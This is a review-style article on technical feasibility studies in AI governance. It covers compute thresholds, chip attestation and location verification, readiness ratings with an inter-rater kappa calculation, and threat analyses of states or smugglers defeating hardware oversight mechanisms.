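# Technical feasibility studies in AI governance research

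## What a technical feasibility study asks about an AI governance proposal

Technical feasibility studies in AI governance examine whether a proposed method of overseeing AI could be built and would work. The proposals range from locating computer chips after they are sold to checking whether a rival country is complying with an AI treaty. Some need only inspectors and paperwork, while others depend on hardware that doesn't exist yet or on existing hardware withstanding attackers it has never faced. Researchers assess the proposals using laboratory tests, cost estimates, interviews with engineers and comparisons with older technologies.

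Many of these studies come from policy institutes such as RAND, a US research organization with a long history in defense, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Others come from university groups such as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and research nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on how governments could halt dangerous AI development. Industry associations supply some of the engineering. The Confidential Computing Consortium, for instance, documents the strengths and weaknesses of protected processors. The groups overlap a good deal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 workshop, and its authors come from RAND, Oxford, two safety nonprofits and six other universities. An author's affiliation tends to determine a study's starting assumptions.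 MIRI's researchers, for example, want limits that bind every country, so they assume a government that is trying to cheat, while someone writing about export controls may have a smuggler in mind.

### Why computing power became the main target

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, processors work through huge quantities of data and gradually adjust the weights to improve the model's outputs. One complete training process is called a training run, and using the finished model is called inference. Both training and inference are done mostly on AI chips, which are processors specialized for this arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's H100 or Google's TPU. Data centers hold thousands of these chips. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips,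 while running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a consumer hard drive.

"Compute" is the field's word for processing power. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one elementary calculation such as a multiplication. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second and pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 29 days.

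Governments have written rules around such totals, known as FLOP thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and places extra duties on its developer. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until a second order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that these rules relied on companies' self-reported figures, and that no government had an independent technical means of checking them. Much of the feasibility research is an attempt to develop ways to do this.

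*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives what has become the standard case for regulating compute, even though data, algorithms and skilled people matter too. Compute is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and a large data center can cover several football fields. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut off a user, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, and no comparable measure exists for talent. Very few companies can make advanced chips, and this fourth property supports the other three because a government that wants to track new chips has few factories to watch.

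Sastry and colleagues stated some of this argument's limits. An operator can put a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal what its chips are computing. Better algorithms also make compute thresholds less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ after between just under seven months and about two years. A mechanism that takes four years to develop may therefore enforce a threshold that is already out of date.

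### Provers, verifiers and attestation

Most of the proposals involve the same two parties, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the prover and the verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. The prover is the company or government whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the regulator, foreign state or third party that checks it. Verification would be easy if the verifier could read everything, but few provers would agree to that, because they have secrets they may legitimately keep, including their model weights, code and users' data.

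Attestation is the usual way around this. It is a hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a feature built into AI chips or their servers that reports on, proves or limits how people use them. In the sequence O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip generates a matching pair of cryptographic keys, one private and one public, and the verifier receives the public key in advance. The chip then records a measurement, such as which firmware (built-in control software) it is running, and signs the record with its private key. The verifier uses the public key to confirm that the signature came from that chip and that nobody altered the record on the way.

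A valid signature proves only that the signer held the private key, so an attacker who extracts the key can use another machine to impersonate the chip. Engineers can make hardware tamper-evident, so that interference leaves traces an inspector can find, or aim to make it tamper-proof, so that an attacker cannot interfere with it. Attestation also covers only what the chip measures. For example, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for controlling chips through mobile networks, NVIDIA's attestation service verifies a chip's firmware and security mode but provides no information about its location.

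A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that keeps code and data safe even from the machine's owner. Combined with attestation, it could let a developer show a regulator that a particular safety test ran on a particular model without revealing the model's weights. The protection is imperfect, and attackers have recovered secrets from earlier TEEs through side channels, which are physical by-products of computation such as power use and timing.

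### Five families of proposal

Chip location proposals aim to establish where an AI chip is after it is sold, mainly to catch smuggling into countries under export controls. In the most common design, a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge being sent must come from less than 1,500 kilometers away. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) puts the typical precision at the level of a country.

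Compute accounting means recording how much compute an organization used and for what, so that an outsider can check both the total and how it was divided. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which a data center keeps a register of its chips' work, the verifier confirms the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm 7 million, the unconfirmed 200,000 would cover only about 3 percent of the 29-day run in the earlier illustration. Over a year, monthly gaps of that size would add up to about a third of the run.

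Weight security means protecting a model's weights from theft. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, without paying for the training or accepting the developer's restrictions. Proposals cover access controls, isolated networks and hardened hardware, and RAND grades such protection from SL1 to SL5 according to the attackers it should stop. Prevention matters because the loss is hard to undo. Ordinary training already leaves many copies on many chips, and Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. He adds that a developer could extract weights from its own secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on the developer to guard them.

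Model evaluation tests what a model can do, for example whether it helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A feasibility study has to consider whether the test measures the danger and whether the model tested is the one in use. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) could help with the second problem but not the first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing companies as well as models. Auditors would receive confidential information and examine security practices, internal uses of AI and safety decisions.

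The same analysis applies to governments under a treaty. Baker and colleagues adapt a scheme from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states' nuclear declarations are correct and complete. For AI, the verifier must confirm that declared uses of compute follow the rules and that no large undeclared uses exist. A government determined to cheat will do so in whichever way is less likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden data centers, that government will hide a data center and face a 30 percent chance of being caught.

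### Technical, organizational and political feasibility

This literature uses "feasible" in three senses. A proposed system is technically feasible if someone can build it, organizationally feasible if institutions can run it, and politically feasible if those with power will accept it.

Data-center inspection is technically ready but would be harder to run and to get governments to accept. A country declares its sites, and inspectors visit, count the chips and check a random sample against a register. Cameras may watch the racks between visits. This needs no new technology, so *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gave periodic inspections its highest mark for technological readiness. Running the system is harder because somebody must train the inspectors and build a register for millions of chips already in circulation, which,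 as far as Scher and Thiergart knew, nobody had tracked centrally. Governments must also consent to let foreign inspectors in, possibly to military sites. The START nuclear treaties offer some precedent, since Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. Barnett still thinks today's leaders are unlikely to agree to the same for AI.

Other proposals fail for different reasons. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits and judge the top two "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", even for a willing company. Ansari rates remotely disabling chips as a research and development problem technically but as speculative politically, because few states would buy hardware that a foreign government can switch off.

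These senses of feasibility also trade off against one another. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often substitute for missing technology. A verifier who can enter the building, for example, has less need for a secure chip. Technology can also substitute for access, since a chip that reports only its general location might replace inspectors that a government would refuse to admit. A single grade hides these tradeoffs and can leave the type of difficulty unclear. In Scher and Thiergart's ratings, "Low" can mean either politically intractable or technically very difficult, and a reader deciding whether to fund engineers or diplomats needs to know which.

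### The full form of a feasibility claim

Ansari complains that policy papers invoke hardware mechanisms without asking whether engineers can build them, at what cost, on what timeline and against what threat. This is too harsh as a charge against the whole field, since O'Gara's co-authors include hardware engineers, but it shows that a usable claim must specify the mechanism, its job, the adversary it has to withstand, its cost and the date by which it would be ready.

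The claim "Location verification is feasible" includes none of the five. The omission matters in practice because the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate".

A technical feasibility study examines whether a mechanism can do a particular job against a particular adversary. In a proposal to track AI chips, the mechanism could be a timed reply over the internet, a GPS receiver, a new chip with a hardened key, or a human inspector. GPS signals are easy to fake, but timed replies are harder to fake because distance can only add delay. The job could be to show that one chip is still in roughly the right country, or to account for every AI chip a state possesses, which fails if older chips lack the feature. The adversary could be a reseller with forged paperwork or an intelligence service with a laboratory,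 and only the intelligence service is likely to be able to extract the chip's private key.

The cost and date depend on those choices. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that setting up and maintaining a software-based timing system would cost less than $1 million over several years, not including any chip redesign. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure on-chip location mechanisms were at least two years away. By September 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) had reported a rudimentary timing prototype on H100 chips and a version under development at NVIDIA. The prototype does not show that such a mechanism is secure, because a working timing check would need further work to withstand a state with physical access to the chip.

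When studies leave parts of the feasibility question unspecified, they appear to disagree more than they do. Aaron Scher co-wrote both MIRI studies, but the 2024 study rates timing-based location tracking "High" and the 2025 study rates hardware-enabled location tracking "Low". The 2025 rating refers to secure hardware features, some of which are still being designed, so the two ratings cover different mechanisms.

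The modest claim is roughly that a software update that times signed replies can show that an H100 is in about the right country, even if a reseller who cannot extract the chip's key tries to fake its location. Setup and upkeep would cost under $1 million. The update could be ready between late 2026 and late 2028, based on Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to four years. The ambitious claim is that new chips with hardened keys could locate all of a rival state's AI compute, even if that state's own intelligence services tried to prevent it. Based on Scher and Thiergart's figures, this would take at least two years of development and testing, then more than a year before the new chips make up most of the world's stock. They do not estimate its cost.

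## Reviews that rate mechanisms on a readiness scale

Specifying a claim this fully takes a paragraph per mechanism, and a policymaker comparing twenty mechanisms usually wants something shorter. Several reviews therefore grade each mechanism by how close it is to use. The grades are easy to quote, but they depend heavily on what the reviewer counts as ready.

### The nine technology readiness levels

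The usual model for such grades is the technology readiness level (TRL). According to NASA, its researcher Stan Sadin devised a seven-level version in 1974, and the agency adopted nine levels in the 1990s. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) traces the idea to researchers and mission planners having different views of when a technology was proven. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) sets out what each of the nine levels requires. The right-hand column below shows how Ansari later grouped the levels for AI governance.

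| TRL | What somebody has shown | Ansari's tier, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic scientific principle holds | Speculative |
| 2 | The principle has a possible application | Requires R&D |
| 3 | Analysis and experiments support the critical function | Requires R&D |
| 4 | The components work together in a laboratory | Near-term |
| 5 | The components work in a realistic environment | Near-term |
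| 6 | A model or prototype of the system works in a realistic environment | Near-term |
| 7 | A prototype at or near full scale works in space | Currently deployable |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests | Currently deployable |
| 9 | The finished system has worked on a real mission | Currently deployable |

In the engineering programs where it is normally used, the scale seems to predict delays and cost overruns. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 US Department of Defense programs. Programs whose technologies had reached level 7 when system development began finished practically on time and on budget. Those with less mature technologies overran their development costs by 32 percent on average and finished 20 months late.

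The scale leaves out several things that matter for AI governance, starting with integration. It grades components one at a time, but an engineer at the power-equipment maker Alstom told Olechowski and colleagues that a technology isn't ready until it integrates with what surrounds it. For example, NVIDIA's H100 AI chip can protect and attest work on a single chip, but Ansari reported in April that this protection did not yet extend to jobs spread across several chips, and leading training runs use thousands.

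The readiness scale also leaves out manufacturing. A single successful mission is enough for level 9, because NASA may only ever build one of something. A chip-governance mechanism has to work in millions of chips from a commercial production line. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a separate ten-level scale for manufacturing and further scales for integration.

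The scale's most serious omission is a hostile user. When Mankins writes of a "relevant environment", he means physical conditions. His example for level 6 is a new kind of radiator flown on the Space Shuttle, because weightlessness, vacuum and heat act on it together only in orbit. A chip in the data center of a government that is cheating on a treaty has an owner who is trying to defeat it and can take it to a laboratory.

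Under one of Mankins's rules, a new engine for a launch vehicle already in service doesn't get level 9 just because the vehicle has it. The engine's developers have to start again at whatever level their own evidence supports. By the same reasoning, attestation that works between a cloud company and its customers should drop several levels when the verifier mainly suspects the chip's owner.

### Twenty hardware mechanisms

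For the April 2026 review, Ansari gathered the hardware proposals in the compute-governance literature from 2022 onward and merged those that overlapped, which left 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari then rated each mechanism's readiness at one of four levels. A mechanism is currently deployable if a functional prototype or production system exists, near-term if it needs engineering but no fundamental research, in need of R&D if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and speculative if it has no clear route to implementation. Ansari rated the most advanced publicly documented version of each mechanism and took the more conservative view where sources disagreed about readiness.

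Workload classification, for example, uses signals such as power draw and network traffic to infer whether a cluster is training an AI model. Classifiers have recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, so Ansari rates the method deployable where the data center cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work, and Ansari lowers the rating to near-term for that case. Even that rating seems too high, because it implies that only engineering work remains, which nobody can know without such tests.

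On-chip metering, which counts a chip's operations in hardware, is rated "requires R&D", mainly because there is no functional prototype. The H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations, but they were designed for debugging, and firmware can access them. Tamper-resistant versions exist only as designs. One design would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, which together would take up at most 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for defenses against side-channel attacks.

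Physical inspection, which needs no new technology, is "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labor and cannot watch a site continuously.

Ansari then matched the mechanisms to four settings: domestic regulation, bilateral agreements, a multilateral treaty and industry self-regulation. Domestic regulators can mostly build on what cloud providers already do, such as keeping billing records. Ansari names six core mechanisms for a treaty, four of which still require R&D: on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, a guarded second processor that certifies what a chip has done, and hardware off-switches. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms treaties need most are also the least mature.

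This conclusion is less stark than it sounds, because Ansari rates one of the remaining two core mechanisms, physical inspection, as deployable and the other, control of the chip supply chain, as partly deployable. Ansari also rates chip registries and power monitoring as near-term or better, and considers both well suited to a treaty because they resemble the work of nuclear inspectors. A treaty could therefore begin with physical inspections, chip registries and power monitoring. Most of what isn't ready is the hardware that would let verifiers do their work with less access.

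### Twenty mechanisms for models in use

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) extended the approach to inference, drawing largely on the technical documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026. Of the 20 mechanisms it rated, 15 have a commercial technical basis in production, two are near-term, two require R&D and one is speculative.

Usage accounting is the clearest example of a deployable mechanism. All four providers already count the tokens (word fragments) that each request uses, because they charge by the token. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a provider prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights, but they are much further from deployment because generating them for a leading model takes far too much computation.

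Not all fifteen mechanisms with a commercial basis already work as governance mechanisms. Ansari counts evaluation reporting as deployable because providers offer tools for testing models and recording the results. But none of the providers signs those results cryptographically, so a regulator would have to trust the company's account. Ansari says a signed version still requires R&D. Ansari also finds that none of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

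Ansari's selection method raises the count slightly. From 27 candidates, Ansari kept those with an academic source and some evidence from a vendor, which could include a documented absence, and merged those that overlapped. Ansari dropped two candidates because no vendor offered them. Including them would make the figure 15 of 22.

### How far two raters agreed

Ansari asked Muhammad Babar Imtiaz, an engineer who had not been involved in the work, to rate seven of the 20 mechanisms, chosen at random. Imtiaz received the scale and a written description of each mechanism, but not Ansari's ratings. They gave the same rating to five. They disagreed on cryptographic signing of a model's calls to outside tools and on monitoring a model's written reasoning, both of which Ansari had rated "currently deployable" and Imtiaz rated "near-term".

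Two people who both give many top grades will often match by chance, so agreement on five out of seven may not mean much. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

Ansari placed five mechanisms in the top tier, one in the second and one in the third. Imtiaz placed three, three and one in the same tiers. If each had assigned those grades at random, the chance of agreement on any given mechanism would have been (5×3 + 1×3 + 1×1)/49, or 19/49. They agreed on five of the seven mechanisms, or 35/49, so kappa is (35 − 19)/(49 − 19), or 0.53.

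This version counts all disagreements equally, although confusing "deployable" with "near-term" is a smaller error than confusing it with "speculative". Quadratic weighting penalizes each disagreement by the square of the gap between the ratings, so a gap of one tier counts as 1, two tiers as 4 and three tiers as 9. Ansari and Imtiaz disagreed twice, by one tier each time, for a total penalty of 2. Assigning the same grades at random would have produced an average total penalty of about 7.7, partly because some gaps would have been two tiers wide. The weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 2/7.7, or 0.74. It is higher than the unweighted figure because the raters were never more than one tier apart.

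Ansari chose quadratic weighting, which suits an ordered scale, before comparing the ratings. But with only seven mechanisms, neither the weighted nor the unweighted kappa is very informative. Both raters put zero-knowledge proofs in the third tier, which was an easy judgment. Without that one mechanism, kappa falls to 0.33 with or without weighting.

Imtiaz accepted only three of the five sampled mechanisms that Ansari had called deployable. On tool-call signing, Ansari gave credit for a signing feature that two providers already ship. Imtiaz rated the whole mechanism as described, which ties the call, its arguments and the model's reasoning into one verifiable record and is not yet in wide use. Ansari had decided beforehand to revise a rating only if the gap exceeded one tier, so both disputed ratings stayed the same. Adopting Imtiaz's two ratings would have cut the headline figure from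 fifteen to thirteen.

The exercise also did not test whether Ansari's descriptions were right. Imtiaz worked from them, so the result indicates only how consistently two people apply the scale to the same text.

### Identical tier names, different definitions

The September scale keeps the April scale's four names but changes two of the definitions significantly, although Ansari describes the scales as identical.

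In April, "currently deployable" required a functional prototype or a production system. In September, it required a commercial technical basis in production at a major provider, though Ansari says this does not mean the governance mechanism is complete. A working prototype that no company sells could therefore meet the April definition but not the September one. A commercial feature that covers half of a mechanism meets the September definition more easily than the April one, and this was the point Ansari and Imtiaz disagreed about when rating tool-call signing.

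The definition of "Requires R&D" also changed. In April it meant that a mechanism was plausible but had no working prototype, and it had no timeframe. The September definition is that foundational research exists but key components are missing, with a timeframe of roughly 5 to 10 years. "Near-term" now means roughly 2 to 3 years, so no tier covers a mechanism that is four years away.

The September definitions alone could move on-chip metering to a different tier. In April, Ansari rated it "requires R&D" because it had no prototype, but cited an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years. Under the September time spans, that estimate fits "near-term" better, even though there has been no new engineering work. If metering keeps its old label, readers who know only the September definitions will think it is at least five years away, a year more than the upper end of the estimate.

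Under the September definitions, a company's product decisions can also change a rating. Data centers already meter their electricity, and AI chips report their own power use, but Ansari rates energy monitoring for individual requests as speculative because no provider offers it and there is little academic work on it. A provider that divided its existing readings by request and published them would move the mechanism from the bottom tier to the top. Companies can also withdraw products that support a rating. OpenAI's evaluation platform is part of the evidence for the "deployable" rating of evaluation reporting, and OpenAI scheduled it to shut down on November 30, 2026.

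### The MIRI ratings and where they overlap

In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded the readiness of 35 interventions that could support a halt to dangerous AI development. "High" means there are no technological hurdles, "Medium" means real-world use needs significant effort, and "Low" means functional prototypes are lacking and important aspects remain undefined. They rated 15 interventions High, 12 Medium and 8 Low. The paper lists the grades in a single table without giving a separate reason for each, and the team calls them preliminary best estimates. On MIRI's website, they describe the paper's ideas as relatively nascent and as a starting point for later work.

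Several of these interventions correspond closely to mechanisms in Ansari's April review.

| Mechanism | Ansari, April 2026 | Barnett and colleagues, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centers | Currently deployable | High |
| Watching for new chip factories | Currently deployable | High |
| Monitoring use through the chip itself | Requires R&D | Low |
| Tracking location through secure hardware | Requires R&D | Low |
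| Restricting chipmaking equipment | Currently deployable | Medium |
| Limiting connections between chips at the data center | Near-term | High |

The two reviews agree on the first four rows, but their agreement on the first three is only partly independent because Ansari cites the MIRI grades among the grounds for those ratings. Their agreement on the fourth, hardware location tracking, is closer to independent because Ansari relied on other sources there.

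On chipmaking equipment, Ansari points to existing export restrictions on the advanced lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML. Barnett and colleagues at MIRI gave equipment controls a lower grade, perhaps because they had a global halt in mind, and keeping such equipment from every country that might build a secret factory is harder than keeping it from a few. Still, Ansari's rule was to adopt the more conservative view when sources disagreed, and the review cites MIRI's High for monitoring new factories without mentioning its Medium for controlling equipment.

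The last row is harder to interpret because MIRI gives a single High grade to data-center controls as a group, and a reader cannot tell which controls justified the grade. The group includes switches that disable chips, limits on connections and workload classification. Ansari rates these separately, from "currently deployable" for classification at a cooperative site to "requires R&D" for off-switches built into the chip.

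### What published literature can support

GAO describes a readiness assessment as an evidence-based process that draws on data from developing and testing the technology. GAO has found that even with such data, over-optimism about maturing technologies led to cost growth and delay in many government programs. A literature review has less evidence to draw on. Ansari acknowledges that the April ratings are one author's assessment, made without formal expert elicitation, and that chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further along than their publications indicate.

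These limits affect some ratings more than others. A "deployable" rating is good evidence that a product exists, because anyone can check, but much weaker evidence that the product would catch a cheat. When a reviewer reports no prototype, the only evidence is that nobody has published one, and a single announcement can overturn the reviewer's finding. Near-term ratings are the least secure because they are forecasts of how much work remains, usually on something nobody has tested in its intended use.

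Ratings also gain authority as people cite them. MIRI's "Low" for on-chip monitoring began as a provisional grade in a workshop paper. Nine months later, it helped justify a tier in a longer review. A policymaker who reads both papers could easily mistake the two ratings for separate findings.

The ratings are still useful for deciding where to spend money, because they separate mechanisms that mainly need inspectors and legal authority, such as data-center visits, from those that need engineers, such as metering. They are a poor basis for a legal mandate, and Ansari advises governments to fund research on immature mechanisms before writing them into law. Nobody has fabricated either of the leading designs for on-chip metering or tested one against physical attack, so further reading could not establish whether they would survive such an attack.

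## Threat analyses and the choice of adversary

Whether a chip feature would survive an attack depends on the attacker. Threat analyses therefore start with the attacker's motives, access and budget, then consider whether the feature would withstand the attack. Two analysts who agree on all the engineering can still reach opposite conclusions if they assume different attackers.

### One key, three adversaries

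Attestation, in which a chip signs reports about itself with a private key, is a good example.

Attestation of a single chip works today for a firm that wants to comply. Such a firm has no reason to attack the key, so the main risks are malware, a badly configured server or a careless employee. The H100 already has some defenses against these. NVIDIA fuses keys into each chip during manufacture, and the chip checks the signature on its firmware when it starts up (secure boot).

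O'Gara and colleagues note that a smuggler who extracts the key from a chip can have a machine in a permitted country answer the location checks for a chip in a forbidden one. If every chip has its own key, the smuggler has to repeat the extraction for each chip, which is worthwhile only if it costs less than the profit on the chip. Disconnecting the chip is cheaper. The exporter then knows that the chip has stopped responding, but this deters the buyer only if there are consequences, such as losing future orders. Attestation can work here if keys are expensive to extract and somebody follows up on chips that stop responding.

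A state that owns the chip and a laboratory has the resources for extensive efforts to extract the key. It may not need to extract anything if a company under its control made the chip, because the company could have kept a copy of the key or built in a hidden weakness (a backdoor). The signatures would still look valid. O'Gara and colleagues consider it safest for chips to generate their own keys instead of receiving them from outside. This removes one opportunity to copy the keys, but the verifier must still trust the circuit that generates them. Nobody has shown that attestation would be reliable when the adversary controls the chipmaker.

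These adversaries differ in money, skill, and how much they mind being caught. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes three contexts partly on this basis. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial one, they spend heavily and don't mind being discovered. A state can move quickly from covert to open by announcing that it is leaving a treaty.

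### Attackers by capability and by role

In the April review, Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors want to avoid license fees or reporting duties, and they mostly attack software, so signed firmware and secure boot can in principle stop them. Well-resourced groups outside government can also attack hardware, but only selected chips. States have specialized laboratories and can take a chip apart completely. Ansari's standard for companies and non-state groups is that cheating should cost more than complying, while cheating by states should leave detectable evidence.

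Ansari also argues that laboratory attacks do not scale, because working on thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a state. Ansari sees a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture as the greater danger, since it reaches the whole production run. The backdoor argument is convincing, but the scale argument is less so because Ansari gives no cost per chip. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. One billion dollars spread over 10,000 chips is $100,000 per chip, more than three times the price of an H100.

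Some mechanisms fail after only a few successful attacks. One proposal would let chips exchange data at high speed only within a small group, so that nobody could combine many groups for a large training run. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips could connect the groups, so an attacker would not have to tamper with the rest.

In September, Ansari applied a more detailed scheme to models in use, classifying attackers by role as well as capability. The attacker may be the model's developer, the deployer who runs the service, a user, or a fine-tuner, who trains an existing model further to change its behavior. Combining these four roles with three levels of capability gives 12 adversaries. Ansari rated each of the 20 mechanisms against each adversary as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable. The table shows how many were adequate against users and deployers.

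| Attacker's role | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Ansari rates 17 mechanisms inadequate and three partial against a high-capability deployer, meaning a state. The three partial ones are attestation from a trusted execution environment (TEE), cryptographic signing of tool calls, and rate limits. Most of the others are features of a commercial platform, such as usage records and content filters, and a state that runs the model on its own machines doesn't need the platform. The same reasoning seems to apply to rate limits. Ansari rates them partial because a deployer must still use a platform to reach commercial scale, but a state with its own data centers may not need one.

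The overall pattern is more reliable than the individual ratings. Ansari rates TEE attestation adequate against a medium-capability fine-tuner but only partial against a low-capability one, although a defense that stops the stronger attacker should also stop the weaker one. Ansari does not rate it adequate against a state deployer, even on the generous assumption that providers have already built it into their services.

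### Why treaties are the hardest case

A cloud customer who distrusts the company running the servers can still trust the company that made the chips. Commercial attestation relies on the chipmaker being an outsider whose keys both sides accept. Under a treaty, the chip's owner, its operator and perhaps its maker may all answer to the government being inspected.

A signature from an American-designed chip would not reassure both the American and Chinese governments. American inspectors checking such chips in China may trust the design, but China may fear that it contains a way to spy on its data centers or disable them. If Chinese inspectors check the same chips in the United States, the owner, the operator and the designer are all American.

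Baker and colleagues also identify several problems with the chips themselves. Chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and they have commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security. They can fix some flaws in firmware, but they usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues expect that without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will have flaws that let a state get around them, though they don't rule out that existing mechanisms are secure enough.

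One way around this is to put the checks in separate devices, such as taps on the cables between chips or sensors that measure power use. Because these devices don't have to be fast, they can be simple, and both governments can examine the design. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected country scan the devices for hidden additions and take a random sample apart. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a more ambitious security processor that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and has a fully open design that resists even state-level attackers. Nobody has yet shown that this design goal is achievable.

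### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof

O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if it makes tampering impossible within the capabilities and budget of "any relevant threat actor". On this definition, a device can be tamper-proof against resellers but not against states. They say protection must hold against well-resourced attackers, "potentially up to and including state-level actors". They present this as a requirement for future research and do not report that any AI chip meets it.

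Researchers give several reasons why protecting AI chips from physical tampering will be difficult. Much of the research on tampering concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas AI chips draw hundreds of watts, so an enclosure has to release heat without giving an attacker a way in. Some of the equipment that attackers use is also getting cheaper. An enclosure that erases its keys or disables the chip when it senses an intrusion would sometimes do so by mistake. If a data center had 10,000 chips and each had one false alarm every ten years, there would be almost three false alarms a day.

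Ansari argues that a tamper-evident standard is enough, by analogy with nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for nuclear material, visits sites and uses remote surveillance. A country could still divert material, but it would risk discovery. Similarly, a country could break into its own chips, but inspectors would later find the evidence. A tamper-evident chip is easier to build than a tamper-proof one. CNAS describes it as a promising and relatively feasible next step, and Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility "High", with one to five years of development.

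Tamper evidence works only if inspectors can reach the devices, find the tampering in time and report it to somebody who will act.

An adversary's access depends partly on how many devices it can tamper with. Baker and colleagues propose inspecting a random sample of enclosures. If inspectors open 200 out of 10,000, they have about an 87 percent chance of finding tampering when the owner has tampered with 100 enclosures, but only about a 10 percent chance when the owner has tampered with five. Sampling therefore suits location checks, because an owner would have to attack many chips to defeat them on a large scale. It works poorly for limits on connections between chips, because a few compromised chips may be enough to defeat them.

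Inspectors would face practical problems too. They would have to confirm that each chip is the one on the register, and chip fingerprinting might help. Chips in large clusters fail often enough that technicians regularly replace them, so an owner may have an innocent explanation for an opened case. Chips also give off no signal like the radiation that can reveal nuclear material at a border. O'Gara and colleagues see a clear limit to how thorough inspections can be, and would ideally have hardware that prevents tampering.

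Timing is a bigger weakness. If inspectors come every 90 days, an owner who starts the 29-day training run described earlier right after one visit will finish about two months before the next, leaving time to copy the weights elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest continuous monitoring with cameras and perimeter controls if visits are too infrequent. This would shorten the delay before detection but require much more access than occasional seal checks.

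Finally, tamper evidence deters cheating only if the cheater cares about being discovered. Scher and Thiergart say that tamper-evident chips need enforcement alongside them, and Ansari notes that the IAEA works with the consent of member states and has no enforcement power of its own. A treaty could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation, and Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent. Such a rule would put pressure on a state that wants to preserve the treaty, but it would do little to deter an openly adversarial state that expects discovery and has accepted the consequences. Tamper evidence is therefore a reasonable standard for catching covert violations, but it cannot replace tamper-proof hardware where the aim is to stop a state from using its chips after it has left the treaty.

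### The security record of trusted execution environments

TEEs are the most mature technology for this kind of attestation, and their record is mixed. Physical attacks have succeeded against some commercial security hardware. Baker and colleagues report several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets got past the security features of leading companies. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. This figure is hard to interpret, because a company that searches more thoroughly for flaws will find more of them. Security can also improve with sustained effort. Breaking secure boot on iPhones was common in the early 2010s and is now much harder.

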